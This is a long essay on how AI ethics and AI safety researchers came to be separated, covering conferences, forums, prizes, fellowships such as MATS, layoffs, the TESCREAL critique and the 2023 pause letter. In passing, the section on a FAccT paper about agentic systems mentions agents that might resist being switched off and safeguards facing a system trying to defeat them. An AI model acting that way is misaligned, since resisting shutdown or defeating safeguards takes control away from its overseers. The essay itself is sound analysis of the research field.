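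Researchers may have taken sponsorship decisions as a sign of who was welcome. FAccT suspended Google's sponsorship in 2021, after Gebru's departure and the firing of Margaret Mitchell, who had led the company's ethical AI team with her. Researchers at AI companies might have concluded that the conference was hostile to their employers. But FAccT did not exclude them as individuals, and one of the four programme chairs for 2027 works at Google Research. The Alignment Forum, by contrast, has had company researchers among its core members.

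### Workshops and prizes

Safety organisations also went to the large machine learning conferences to find new people. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, ran several programmes at these conferences in 2022. Its *Field Building* lists a workshop on machine learning safety at NeurIPS, a competition there to detect functions hidden inside neural networks, and three paper prizes at a computer vision conference.

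The workshop gave awards for the best papers and separate awards for "AI Risk Analyses", according to the ML Safety Newsletter. The second kind rewarded relabelling quite directly. A researcher who makes image classifiers harder to fool could run the same experiments, add an analysis of how they bear on the risks of advanced AI, and compete for the money. If the analysis were good, this would mislead nobody, but the paper would still reach new readers as a contribution to AI safety.

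The organisers also wanted to persuade researchers to move into safety. Oliver Z, recruiting for the center on the Effective Altruism Forum, described a future in which most machine learning researchers know the arguments for AI risk and a significant proportion work directly on safety. In *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023), the center estimated the benefit of the workshop, the competition and a social event in "Quality-Adjusted Research Years". The estimates came from a model, which the center itself called tentative. They are good evidence of the center's aims but weaker evidence that anyone changed field.

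Other prizes were for arguments about the future. The Future Fund, the charitable arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that informed its assumptions about AI. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, before the contest closed. Open Philanthropy then ran a smaller contest, with $225,000 in prizes, in which entrants could estimate either the probability of human-level AI by 2043 or the probability of an existential catastrophe if such AI arrived by 2070. It drew 135 entries (Schukraft, 2023).

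This contest probably did not just reward conformity, because two-thirds of the marks depended on how far an essay changed a judge's beliefs, and Open Philanthropy (2023) disclosed that its panel's estimates of the chance of catastrophe already ranged from about 5% to 50%. A persuasive sceptic could win $50,000, but still had to spend months on the funder's question. Someone who thought welfare algorithms deserved the attention instead could not enter an essay about them.

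### Ahmed's study of the safety community

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues then at Princeton, makes the most detailed argument that conferences and forums shape researchers. It appeared in 2024 in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a special issue of the internet studies journal First Monday. Ahmed and her colleagues asked how the AI safety community built and maintained an epistemic culture, which is a group's shared way of deciding what counts as knowledge.

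They worked qualitatively, by describing the community's institutions and practices. Ahmed explained on a philosophy podcast, Overthink's *Episode 101*, that they began with the Future Fund and looked at who did AI safety work. They found people from a few disciplines, mainly computer science, engineering, statistics, mathematics, physics and philosophy. Many had read the same small set of books, among them Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The study then examined four sites, which Princeton CITP lists in its summary of a talk by Ahmed:

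- **Web forums and career advice**, through which newcomers find the community and learn what it would like them to work on. Researchers post work on the forums without peer review, and others build on it quickly.
- **Forecasting**, in which people estimate when advanced AI will arrive and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe.
- **Research papers**, which turn the community's concerns into technical problems such as alignment.
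- **Prize competitions**, which pay outsiders and members to work on those problems.

Ahmed and her colleagues conclude that groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into a single "AI safety epistemic community". In their account, recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. Open Philanthropy's contest illustrates this because it combined three of the four sites. The entries were forecasts, they competed for a prize, and the foundation encouraged entrants to post them on LessWrong or the Effective Altruism Forum. A student who wrote one essay could practice the community's methods, gain an audience and perhaps get a job offer.

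The study therefore describes a plausible way venues could sort people, but it provides much less evidence of how often they did. It covers only the safety side, so it can't show whether FAccT, its summer schools and its prizes shape researchers in the same way. It also doesn't follow people over time, so it can't distinguish a physicist who joined LessWrong already worried about extinction from one who became worried there. Starting from one donor's beneficiaries also made it easier to find a close-knit, well-funded community.

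Two of Ahmed's own observations complicate this account. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024), she told Hendrix that some computer science professors took Future Fund money to buy time off teaching and treated it as just another grant. They could use the effective altruism community's institutions without adopting its outlook. She also kept meeting people in the movement's clothing who said they didn't agree with all the ideas but really liked the community. These people, at least, could belong without fully agreeing, which is what the venue explanation would predict.

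Ahmed isn't a neutral observer, since she had earlier worked on the ethics side, at the AI Now Institute, and openly criticizes the safety community. Her study appeared in a special issue for which the editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, collected papers about power that had struggled to get published. Metcalf told Hendrix that earlier reviewers had objected to naming power or to seeming negative about the research community, and that this pressure existed even in "interdisciplinary computing spaces". Dudy, Simson and Long (2026), however, describe FAccT as a niche where critical scholars can speak freely. If both accounts are right, computing venues have filtered out some ethics research as well as some safety research, and a boundary researcher may be rejected for reasons other than being in the wrong camp.

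### An AI agents paper at FAccT

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) shows how a safety concern could get into the main ethics conference. In it, Chan, Salganik and colleagues warned about AI systems that pursue goals with little supervision. The 22 authors came from both communities. One worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and another, Shalaleh Rismani, later helped Bo and colleagues survey researchers across the two fields.

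The paper gives four characteristics that make a system more agentic, especially in combination, rather than dividing systems into agents and non-agents. Suppose someone needs a literature review. With a search engine, she chooses every query and reads every paper. She gives a more agentic system only the topic and leaves the method unspecified. The system acts on the web without her approval at each step, which makes its impact more direct. It behaves as if trained to achieve a measurable goal, and it plans ahead, with each decision depending on earlier ones. She saves time but loses some control over what goes into the review.

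Critics at FAccT and elsewhere had argued that AI agency is a myth that hides the companies and workers behind a system, so the conference's audience had reasons to distrust the subject. Chan and colleagues spend about three pages of their manuscript defining agency and defending the word. They separate agency from responsibility, and compare developers to employers who remain liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm. They agree with the critics about hidden labour and mystification, but argue that if we assume no AI system can have agency, we won't notice when we hand over our own.

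The rest of the framing suits FAccT too. The paper opens with the documented harms of algorithms in health care, finance and policing, and the marginalised communities that bear most of them. It presents its warning as a continuation of existing research on automated decisions. As evidence that the danger isn't just speculation, it cites systems already under development and the commercial and military incentives to build more. The harms it discusses include delayed effects on society, weaker collective decision-making and extreme concentrations of power.

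Alignment Forum readers already expect capable systems that pursue goals, so the author of a post there on the same subject could skip the early steps of the argument, use the word "agent" without defending it, and leave out most of the literature on policing and welfare. Commenters would instead want to know how likely the danger is, how soon it might arrive, and whether a proposed safeguard would work against a system trying to defeat it. The post could contain a half-finished idea and a rough probability. Comments might arrive within hours, but the author would not have a conference paper.

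The four characteristics could appear unchanged in both versions, so most of the difference is relabelling. As with the hiring audit, conversion could come with the next project. FAccT readers might suggest studying which companies gain power from agents, while forum readers might suggest studying whether agents resist being switched off. We can't infer from the published text that the authors changed their argument to please reviewers, because some of the authors were ethics researchers who may have wanted this framing from the beginning.

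FAccT accepted the paper, which counts against any strong version of the venue explanation. The paper also still has readers outside the two camps. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who use software agents, cites it. But the paper had to devote three pages to explaining why its subject is legitimate, space that a specialist in hiring bias can use for results. A student without 21 co-authors might not know which objections to expect.

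### Speed and peer review

Safety researchers often explain their separate venues more simply, saying that peer review takes too long. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, a delay he likened to three years in any other field. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that someone who expects human-level AI within two years may not want to spend time writing papers. A paper submitted in November 2026 to FAccT's 2027 conference will reach its audience the following June, by which time the models it tested may be out of date.

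On this account, safety researchers turned to forums because of what they believed about the pace of AI, and they would have left peer review even if every ethics conference had welcomed them. Machine learning researchers in general have moved the same way, and usually post papers online before peer review.

That habit weakens the argument, though. Researchers can publish a preprint immediately and still send the same paper to a conference, so speed is a good reason to post early but doesn't explain why someone would then skip review. Chan and colleagues did both, posting their paper in February 2023, four months before FAccT met.

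David Krueger, one of that paper's authors, had asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish at machine learning conferences. According to Transformer, they typically gave him three answers: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write such papers, and they were too busy and nobody wanted to. The first two answers have little to do with time and are what we would expect if venues shape people, because a researcher who learns to write on a forum, for readers who are also friends, doesn't gain the skills or contacts needed for a conference.

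Peer review has its own problems. FAccT needed nearly 2,800 reviews from 640 reviewers in 2026, and its chairs admitted that some lacked the detail to be useful. Elsewhere, some overworked academics have used chatbots to do their reviewing. A forum post that attracts five knowledgeable commenters may get better criticism than a conference paper. In *aog's Shortform*, aog defends close-knit groups more generally, arguing that they can develop ideas that seem strange to outsiders but make sense within a shared framework.

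Insularity led to some mistakes that outsiders would have caught. Researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer neural networks, often rediscover existing methods because they don't engage with the established conferences. The publication Transformer makes this criticism of insularity, although its main funder is Coefficient Giving.

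It isn't clear that conferences would fix the deeper problem, a lack of independent checks on research claims. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attack on its central claim. Nine of the ten discussed their limitations seriously. The sample is tiny, and Navaie coded it alone. Conference reviewers rarely rerun experiments, so more peer review wouldn't by itself supply the missing checks.

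Some people in the field are planning a peer-reviewed publication called *An Alignment Journal*. Its organisers call reviewing in alignment research "particularly fragmented" and see significant gaps between the existing venues. A journal could give safety researchers the academic credit that forums don't, but it wouldn't necessarily bring them readers from AI ethics. It might even make it easier for safety researchers to have a full academic career without them.

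### Common ground

A researcher whose work spanned ethics and safety never had to choose between FAccT and the Alignment Forum. NeurIPS, ICML (another large machine learning conference) and the main language-processing conferences publish work on bias and alignment. NeurIPS hosted the first fairness workshop in 2014 and the safety workshop in 2022. Any of these conferences could publish a study of whose opinions reward models favour, for example, as an ordinary paper on language models.

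The general conferences are probably the best evidence against the venue explanation, but they suit researchers with experiments and measurements better than others. Someone who spends a year interviewing people who lost benefits because of an algorithm will find FAccT much more receptive. The general conferences are also so large that two communities can both attend and hardly read each other's work. A researcher who publishes there can put off choosing between the two audiences, but the audiences remain separate.

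Joint venues try to bring the two camps together. A workshop on Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research, first held at NeurIPS in 2023, invited papers on the social harms, safety and alignment of language models. Authors risk little by submitting to a workshop, since they can usually publish the same paper elsewhere later. For the same reason, workshop papers count for less in a job application, and a one-day meeting gives people little time to learn each other's standards.

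The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) has held its own annual conference since 2025, with researchers from universities, companies, nonprofits and governments. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly from the 2026 conference because, unlike FAccT and AIES, it included a substantial technical safety community. Of the 93 people they surveyed, 32 did mainly technical work, 26 sociotechnical, 25 governance and 10 normative. The team had tried to recruit more people from underrepresented areas, so these numbers don't measure the mix of attendees, but they show that one conference could attract people from all four areas.

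Attending the same conference doesn't make people work together. Bo and colleagues found that technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less often than others and tended to put less value on research with human subjects. If ethics researchers come to see IASEAI as a safety conference with a broader name, those who risk the most standing with their colleagues may stay away, leaving ethics represented by people who were already comfortable in both camps.

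The joint venues also arrived late. A student who wanted to work on both subjects in 2018 had FAccT, AIES, the forums and the general conferences. By the time IASEAI first met, she would already have had seven years of publications, reviewers and co-authors. IASEAI's effect will be easier to judge from students who start now, if employers on both sides learn to value papers presented there.

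## The case that training and jobs drew the line

According to the career explanation, training and jobs sort researchers early, when they know least about the alternatives. A doctoral student chooses an adviser before she has her own grant or a paper to submit. The adviser decides which methods she learns and writes her first references, and her fellowship, first job and promotion then build on those methods and references. A student who wants to find out whose preferences reward models encode could become a safety researcher in one department and an ethics researcher in another, even if her beliefs about AI were the same in both.

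Each step also makes switching harder. By her first promotion, her skills, referees and salary depend on one community, and she would have to start again as a junior member of the other.

### Advisers

Some advisers discourage work outside their own tradition. Bo and colleagues interviewed 17 of the researchers in their survey, and several described this kind of pressure. One student, whose adviser cared mainly about benchmarks and building human-level AI, planned to "shoehorn in" more social questions while keeping the thesis looking like ordinary AI research. Another interviewee's mentors opposed any work with human subjects. A third, in a very theoretical group, avoided studies of people because she feared colleagues would think she was there only because she was a woman.

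Students interested in safety had trouble too. David Krueger, now a professor in Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies interpretability at Harvard, compared academics' suspicion to how people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion. A student worried about losing control of AI in 2018 probably had few professors to choose from and a good reason to look outside universities.

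Students can also influence their advisers. Saphra now calls safety research a "super, super hot topic". She and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 that demand for advisers had pushed some academics in natural language processing to embrace mechanistic interpretability. Those who had already studied the inner workings of language models were probably relabelling their work more than converting.

### The route into safety

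The safety community built its own training outside university departments, and students can enter it before they have an adviser. Student groups at many universities run introductory reading courses. Students often get career advice next, much of it from 80,000 Hours, an organisation with roots in effective altruism. Its *AI safety technical research* describes the field as possibly the best way for a suitable person to do good, and offers free individual advice and introductions to people in the field. It also warns that the jobs are hard to get, partly because there are too few managers.

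The main requirement in the 80,000 Hours guide is a strong quantitative background. The organization has seen exceptionally talented people move into safety from other quantitative fields, sometimes in less than a year. At least for technical work, a physicist with no opinion about extinction therefore gets more encouragement than a sociologist who worries about it.

Fellowships turn this interest into a job. Larkin's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists funded programmes for people outside the usual academic and company pipelines, most of which require neither a PhD nor published papers in machine learning. The best known is MATS, which connects fellows with mentors at AI companies, safety nonprofits and government institutes. According to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, 2,210 people completed applications for summer 2026, up from 878 three cohorts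 earlier, and about 120 of them (roughly 5%) got offers.

The pay is good for a trainee. MATS offered $15,000 for 12 weeks, plus housing and meals, according to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, and has since raised the stipend to $19,200. Anthropic's fellowship pays $3,850 a week for four months, according to the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program*. That rate is equivalent to about $200,000 a year.

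MATS has published the formula it used to score applicants to its empirical track, which makes it possible to see how a fellowship selects. The score was

0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills,

where technical execution combined machine learning, software engineering and mathematics. MATS first multiplied the research score by 1 if the applicant's experience directly matched the projects she wanted, by 0.85 if it was adjacent, and by 0.6 if it was distant. Suppose two applicants score 80 out of 100 on everything. The one with directly relevant experience gets 80, and the one with distant experience gets 64. Even a perfect research score would raise the second applicant only to 70.

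A student who had measured demographic bias in reward models might well count as a direct match for a project on reward models. Someone who had spent five years interviewing welfare claimants would probably count as a distant match, and would also score lower on programming and mathematics. This can happen even if nobody at MATS dislikes ethics research, because a mentor with only 12 weeks has good reason to prefer someone who can start immediately. MATS also has separate tracks for policy and governance.

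Fellowships also influence what people study. Mentors at Anthropic pitch project ideas, and fellows choose one to develop with them. MATS applicants apply to particular mentors. Garg, who has been applying for safety research jobs, mostly without success, describes such projects as "more like a bet than a menu" in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (2026). Senior researchers bet on the questions they want newcomers to learn to answer. A student whose question matches none of the projects has to change it or stay away, and either way the programme will have no record of her original idea.

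Most AI safety fellows stay in the field. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay examined the profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships and estimated that about 80% were still working in AI safety. Clay called the estimate directional because it relied on quick judgements about what counts as safety work and on people who had mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn. MATS puts the figure for its earlier fellows at 75%. Anthropic hired over 35% of its past fellows to work full-time on safety.

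These figures fit the career explanation, but they would look much the same if the fellowships had picked people who were going to work on safety anyway. Only 12.4% of the people in Clay's data had done another safety fellowship first, so most were fairly new to this kind of training, though not necessarily to the subject. Clay lists the number who would have entered the field without a fellowship as an open question. Comparing people who narrowly won a place with people who narrowly missed one would give much better evidence, and MATS should have plenty of both, with 2,210 applicants for 120 places.

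### Policy fellowships

Fellowships in Washington also give people with technical or policy expertise a first job in government. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which started with money from Open Philanthropy, places fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) lists pay of $78,000 for junior fellows, $130,000 for fellows and at least $190,000 for senior fellows.

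Critics argued that this training gave one set of concerns an advantage. In 2023 Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had co-written the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, said in Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that effective altruists were smart to reach students early. Their viewpoints, he said, "get locked in place for a long time". Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks and included people who disagreed about them. Politico also found a 2022 Open Philanthropy document under which the programme would consider candidates who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in global catastrophic risks. In the same document, Open Philanthropy said it valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect candidates to hold any particular worldview.

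Other programmes draw the boundary differently. GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026* asks for "a serious interest in using your career" to help the world through the transition to advanced AI. Many ethics researchers could truthfully claim this, but the wording will sound more familiar to people from the safety community. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* announced 15 fellows for 2026, with backgrounds ranging from defence technology to climate resilience. A broad programme like this may be the easiest of the three for a boundary researcher to enter without choosing a camp.

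### The route into ethics

People usually enter AI ethics through universities. A student takes a doctorate in law, philosophy, a social science or computer science, or at an information school, where researchers study computing together with the people and institutions that use it. She can then apply for an academic post, a job on a company's responsible-AI team, or a position at a research or advocacy group such as Data & Society or the Algorithmic Justice League. Many departments and employers select entrants separately, so there is no single acceptance rate to compare with MATS's.

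This route is slower and usually pays less at the start. The average doctoral stipend in computer science is about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff, according to Transformer. But pay differs more between universities and companies than between ethics and safety. 80,000 Hours guesses that academic safety jobs pay less than those at companies and nonprofits, and an engineer on a company's responsible-AI team could earn far more than a safety researcher at a university. Pay favoured safety mainly because the safety route led more often to companies and to nonprofits that compete with them for staff.

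Promotion adds a different pressure, because universities typically judge junior professors after a fixed number of years and some kinds of research produce papers much faster than others. One of Bo and colleagues' interviewees said a computational paper cost under $1,000. Another had to abandon a $300,000 study of people working with AI after losing a grant. A third said fieldwork with outside partners might take ten times as long and still be smaller in scale. A boundary researcher who combines experiments on models with interviews may therefore have fewer papers than a colleague who only runs experiments. She may also need to find senior referees who can judge both kinds of work.

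Company researchers need their employer's permission to publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff reviewed papers, mostly for how they would look. People avoided projects they did not expect to pass review. This could affect a study of discrimination as easily as a study of deception. A researcher with no published work would also find it harder to move to a university later.

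### When companies cut ethics jobs

The career explanation also has to account for people losing their jobs. In December 2020 Timnit Gebru left Google after a dispute over her paper on language models. She said Google had fired her, while the company said it had accepted her resignation. In February 2021 Google fired her co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, and accused her of moving confidential files outside the company. Mitchell had been searching her own messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Two of the best-known people in the field had lost their jobs within three months, which gave students reason to doubt that a company ethics team offered a stable career.

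Several other companies then reduced their teams:

- **Meta** disbanded its Responsible Innovation team in September 2022. In November 2023 it broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the staff to work on generative AI.
- **Twitter** cut nearly all of its machine learning ethics team in November 2022, soon after Elon Musk bought the company.
- **Microsoft** had about 30 people on its ethics and society team in 2020. It reduced the team to seven in October 2022 and eliminated it in March 2023, but kept a separate Office of Responsible AI.

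Most of these cuts came during much larger layoffs, so they don't prove that the companies had turned against ethics research in particular. But the timing mattered, because many ethics researchers were looking for work just as employers began to want people who could test and control language models, after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. A researcher whose work spanned ethics and safety, and who was on the job market in early 2023, had an obvious reason to emphasise the safety work on her CV.

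It is harder to show that many people did so. The best-known people who left mostly moved out of the large companies. Gebru founded DAIR, and Rumman Chowdhury, who had led Twitter's team, co-founded a nonprofit that organises public tests of AI models. Mitchell stayed in industry, but at Hugging Face, a smaller company that hosts openly available models. None of the three adopted AI safety as their main label. But prominent people could use their reputations to attract donors or choose an employer, while a junior engineer who needed a job may have accepted whatever title was offered. Nobody seems to have tracked the laid-off staff systematically.

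The dismissals also pushed some researchers towards open opposition. Thousands of Google employees and outside academics signed a protest over Gebru's treatment. Gebru had already criticised Google's practices before she left, but she no longer had to do so through the company's internal channels. The dismissals probably widened the existing separation by workplace, since more of the leading ethics researchers now studied the companies from outside.

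Safety jobs weren't always secure either. In May 2024 OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, less than a year after promising it a fifth of the company's computing power, and in October it disbanded a team that advised on readiness for human-level AI. Google DeepMind later pulled back from some of its work on mechanistic interpretability, Transformer reported. But when safety researchers lost or left a job, other employers wanted the same work. Jan Leike, who had co-led Superalignment, joined Anthropic the month OpenAI dissolved the team. When ethics researchers left a company in 2022 and 2023, its competitors were often making similar cuts.

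### What researchers themselves report

The August 2026 study by Bo and colleagues provides rare data on how researchers in both communities experience career pressure. The team asked about obstacles to research with human subjects, such as interviews and behavioural experiments, but not whether anyone had changed camps or felt pressure to do so.

The 93 participants rated how much each of a dozen obstacles had affected their ability to do this research, and the team converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 4. Concern about career opportunities averaged only 0.93, and concern about acceptance at their usual publication venues averaged 1.0. Lack of time averaged 2.6, lack of funding 2.3 and lack of collaborators or advisers 1.7. Taken alone, these ratings suggest that few people avoid human research because they expect it to damage their careers. The interviews about discouraging advisers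 show that the pressure can be severe for some people, but the team didn't measure how common this is.

Of the 93 participants, 77 identified with more than one research area, but these areas were kinds of work, such as technical research or governance. Someone who tests models for deception and also writes about safety regulation would belong to two areas without working with an ethics researcher. The 77 are therefore not all boundary researchers, and their number seems to be weak evidence against strong sorting.

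In the survey, technical researchers, who collaborated least across areas, also had a weaker preference for methods with human subjects than sociotechnical researchers did. Participants rated how serious four risks were (programmers losing their skills, languages dying out, biased decisions in courts and hiring, and human extinction) and how useful various methods would be for addressing each one. For serious harms that are already happening, sociotechnical researchers rated methods with human subjects 0.74 points more useful than other methods. Technical researchers' preference was 0.32 points smaller. The groups did not differ significantly in how serious they thought the risks were.

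This result fits the career explanation quite well. If people with different training agree about the dangers but disagree about what counts as good evidence, they could end up in separate communities without disagreeing deeply about values. But people choose a discipline partly because they like its methods. The agreement may also be unusually strong in this sample because Bo and colleagues recruited mainly at IASEAI's joint conference.

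The low career score should also be read with some caution. About 71% of participants worked or studied in universities, and only seven worked in industry. Researchers who had left the field because they couldn't find a job were unlikely to be at the conference. Only 16 participants had eight or more years of experience, so most could not have described the 2018 job market from memory.

### Cheap titles

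Some of this apparent sorting may only reflect a change of job title. A researcher could move from a responsible-AI team to a safety team and run the same tests on the same models. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that much relevant academic work, including research on interpretability and adversarial examples, isn't labeled as safety. One of Bo and colleagues' interviewees suggested that research on how people use computers might appeal more to the safety community if researchers changed its vocabulary and stated motivation.

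Institutions change their labels too. MATS used to stand for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars and now stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security. Transparency is also in FAccT's name, so some of the 75% of fellows who stayed in "alignment, transparency, and security" may do work that would fit at an ethics conference. The British government's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in 2025 without replacing its staff. Comparing titles before and after such changes would suggest that people had changed fields even if their research had stayed the same.

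Researchers can easily change their job title, but not the professional ties that often come with it. In 2025 MATS asked its former fellows how the programme had helped them. Of those who answered, 32 mentioned research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. The respondents chose to take part and were probably more successful than average. Still, the skills and the CV could help someone get many technical jobs, including on an ethics team, while a safety mentor's connections and reference are most useful in safety.

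Relabelling work as safety research is also easier for engineers than for sociologists. An engineer who tests language models for bias can do it quickly, and may already meet the requirements for a safety fellowship. A sociologist who interviews people affected by the same models would first need to learn programming and a good deal of mathematics, or find one of the smaller number of safety jobs that don't require them. If the safety job market drew in boundary researchers, it probably drew in the engineers first and left the sociologists in ethics, whatever either group believed about the future of AI.

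## The case that politics and group loyalty drew the line

Colleagues also use job titles to tell whose side someone is on. According to the political explanation, "AI ethics" and "AI safety" began as names for subjects and came to refer to camps. A researcher who used the other camp's vocabulary or signed its letters risked her standing in her own, so she might keep to one camp even if no donor, reviewer or employer had asked her to.

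Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, compare the split between AI ethics and AI safety to what political scientists call ideological sorting, in which people's opinions collapse into mutually exclusive bundles. A view on whether an AI system could escape its developers' control doesn't commit anyone to a view on whether courts should use COMPAS. But if certain views on the two questions usually go together, people start to guess a stranger's whole outlook from a single remark. Each camp may then mistake someone with an unusual combination of views for a member of the other.

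Bristow and colleagues recommend what they call "surprising validators", people who publicly agree with the other side or disagree with their own. Boundary researchers are well placed to play this role, but if the political explanation is right, fewer of them will try as the quarrel gets worse.

### The TESCREAL argument

The most sweeping charge against AI safety comes from Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres. They coined the acronym TESCREAL while Torres was curating a series on modern eugenics, according to Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* It stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four movements hope technology will take humanity beyond its biological limits, through enhanced bodies, superhuman machines or space settlement.

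DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* introduces their paper with a question: how did artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do almost anything a person can, become a dominant goal in AI? Their argument has roughly four steps:

1. Engineers can test a system built for a defined task. Nobody can properly test one whose uses are undefined, so "safe AGI" is not a coherent engineering goal. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, puts this point at the centre of her summary.
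2. Since AGI makes little sense as engineering, its appeal must come from somewhere else. Gebru and Torres trace it to the eugenics of the twentieth century, which first tried to improve humanity by controlling who had children and later hoped to do so with genetic technology.
3. Transhumanists extended that ambition to a superior successor to humanity, and AGI became the means of reaching it. People who fear AGI and people who want to hurry towards it therefore share a vision of the future.
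4. Talk of safety and of benefiting humanity lets companies pursue this vision while their systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power.

If the argument is right, an ethics researcher who joined a safety project would be associating herself with a movement that has discriminatory roots, rather than just working on a neighbouring subject with different priorities. Her colleagues would then have a moral reason to object. The choice of label matters more under this explanation of the divide than under any other.

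Safety advocates and AGI developers did come from some of the same circles, and some of this history is well documented. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* begins with the Extropians, a 1990s mailing list whose members included Nick Bostrom, a teenage Eliezer Yudkowsky and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. In 2010 Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, who became their first major investor.

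Shared intellectual origins are weaker evidence of what safety researchers believe now. Someone who entered the field through *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* may never have read any Extropian writing. Bristow and colleagues point out that even the critics of TESCREAL are unsure how widely AI researchers endorse these ideas. Effective altruists also disagree about longtermism. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that, of about 250 people active in the movement, roughly 30% approved of its shift towards longtermist causes and 35% did not. A critic with larger samples replied that the most engaged members do put AI risk and biosecurity first.

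The first step does not depend on the other three, either. A safety researcher could agree that nobody knows how to test all-purpose systems and conclude that companies should stop building them. Gebru, who has urged the European Parliament to slow the AI industry down, might agree with that policy while rejecting the people and ideas associated with it.

### The complaint about AI ethics

Safety researchers' main complaint is that ethics researchers underestimate how quickly AI is improving. Nobody can yet ensure that a very capable system will pursue the goals people give it. Safety researchers therefore worry that someone who works only on today's biased software may be rearranging the deck chairs on the Titanic, as Bristow and colleagues put it.

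They also complain of mockery. Critics had called fear of extinction a fetish and a pseudo-religion, and language models "spicy autocorrect". *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), the first version of the essay by Bristow and colleagues, quotes someone who expected to be "mocked and treated like a crazy person" for raising the subject, and to suffer for it in the job market. Ethics researchers had a similar grievance, because some had lost jobs after warning about algorithmic harm and then watched companies invest in the other camp's concerns.

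Another complaint is that ethics research is partisan. Some people on the safety side have dismissed its subjects as one-sided "pet issues", or described the claim that talk of extinction "distracts" from present harms as a fight over status. Such dismissals give an ethics researcher little reason to explain her evidence.

The complaint about capabilities has held up better than the one about partisanship. Developers have since turned language models into agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision, which is hard to reconcile with calling them "autocorrect". But whether a court's software wrongly flags more black defendants is a factual question, whatever the politics of the person asking.

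### Left and libertarian

People often place ethics researchers on the social-justice left and safety researchers in Silicon Valley's libertarian wing. Some early safety funding fits this picture. ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia* (2023) reports that Thiel, a prominent libertarian, donated $1.6 million to Yudkowsky's institute, though he has since distanced himself from its views.

Effective altruists in general lean left, which doesn't match this account. In the movement's own 2024 survey, about 70% placed themselves on the left or centre-left, 12% in the centre, 7% among libertarians and under 5% on the right. The libertarian share had been larger a decade earlier. Among American adults, YouGov's *Political Viewpoint* (2024) found 6% on the far left, 11% on the left and 9% on the centre-left, or 26% altogether. The comparison is rough, because effective altruists live in many countries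 and the two surveys offered different choices, but wording alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 44 points.

Of 228 effective altruists who called themselves left in 2022 and whose later answers could be matched, 61 called themselves centre-left in 2024. This shift could make effective altruism less congenial to someone from a radical campaign group without making it libertarian.

Effective altruists are only a stand-in for safety researchers, many of whom never joined the movement. The gap in evidence is larger for AI ethics researchers, for whom nobody seems to have published comparable figures. Justen places them in a "broader left-leaning coalition" that he calls Bluesky AI, after the social network, but that is an observer's judgement. He also works for a journalism centre that Coefficient Giving funds. Asking FAccT authors and MATS fellows the same questions would resolve much of this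 uncertainty.

If ethics researchers do lean left, much of the quarrel has been between people who vote for the same parties. They could still disagree in ways that a single left-right scale would miss, such as over markets, technology companies, and whether to focus first on the worst-off people alive today or on everyone who might ever live.

### The pause letter

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The institute's staff wrote it in consultation with the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, among others. Most signatories first saw the text when the institute asked them to sign. The letter eventually collected 31,810 signatures.

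The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", the paper at the centre of Gebru's dispute with Google. Three of its authors publicly objected. Margaret Mitchell said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the letter took questionable ideas for granted and promoted a story about AI that suited supporters of the institute, whose major donors included the Musk Foundation. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said. Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender criticised the letter on Twitter.

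The Future of Life Institute replied within days in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It named discrimination, misinformation, concentrated economic power and damage to workers as harms that deserved attention, and listed laws it had supported to address them. It said present and future harms were "not mutually exclusive challenges". This answered the charge of indifference, but not Mitchell's objection to who was setting the priorities.

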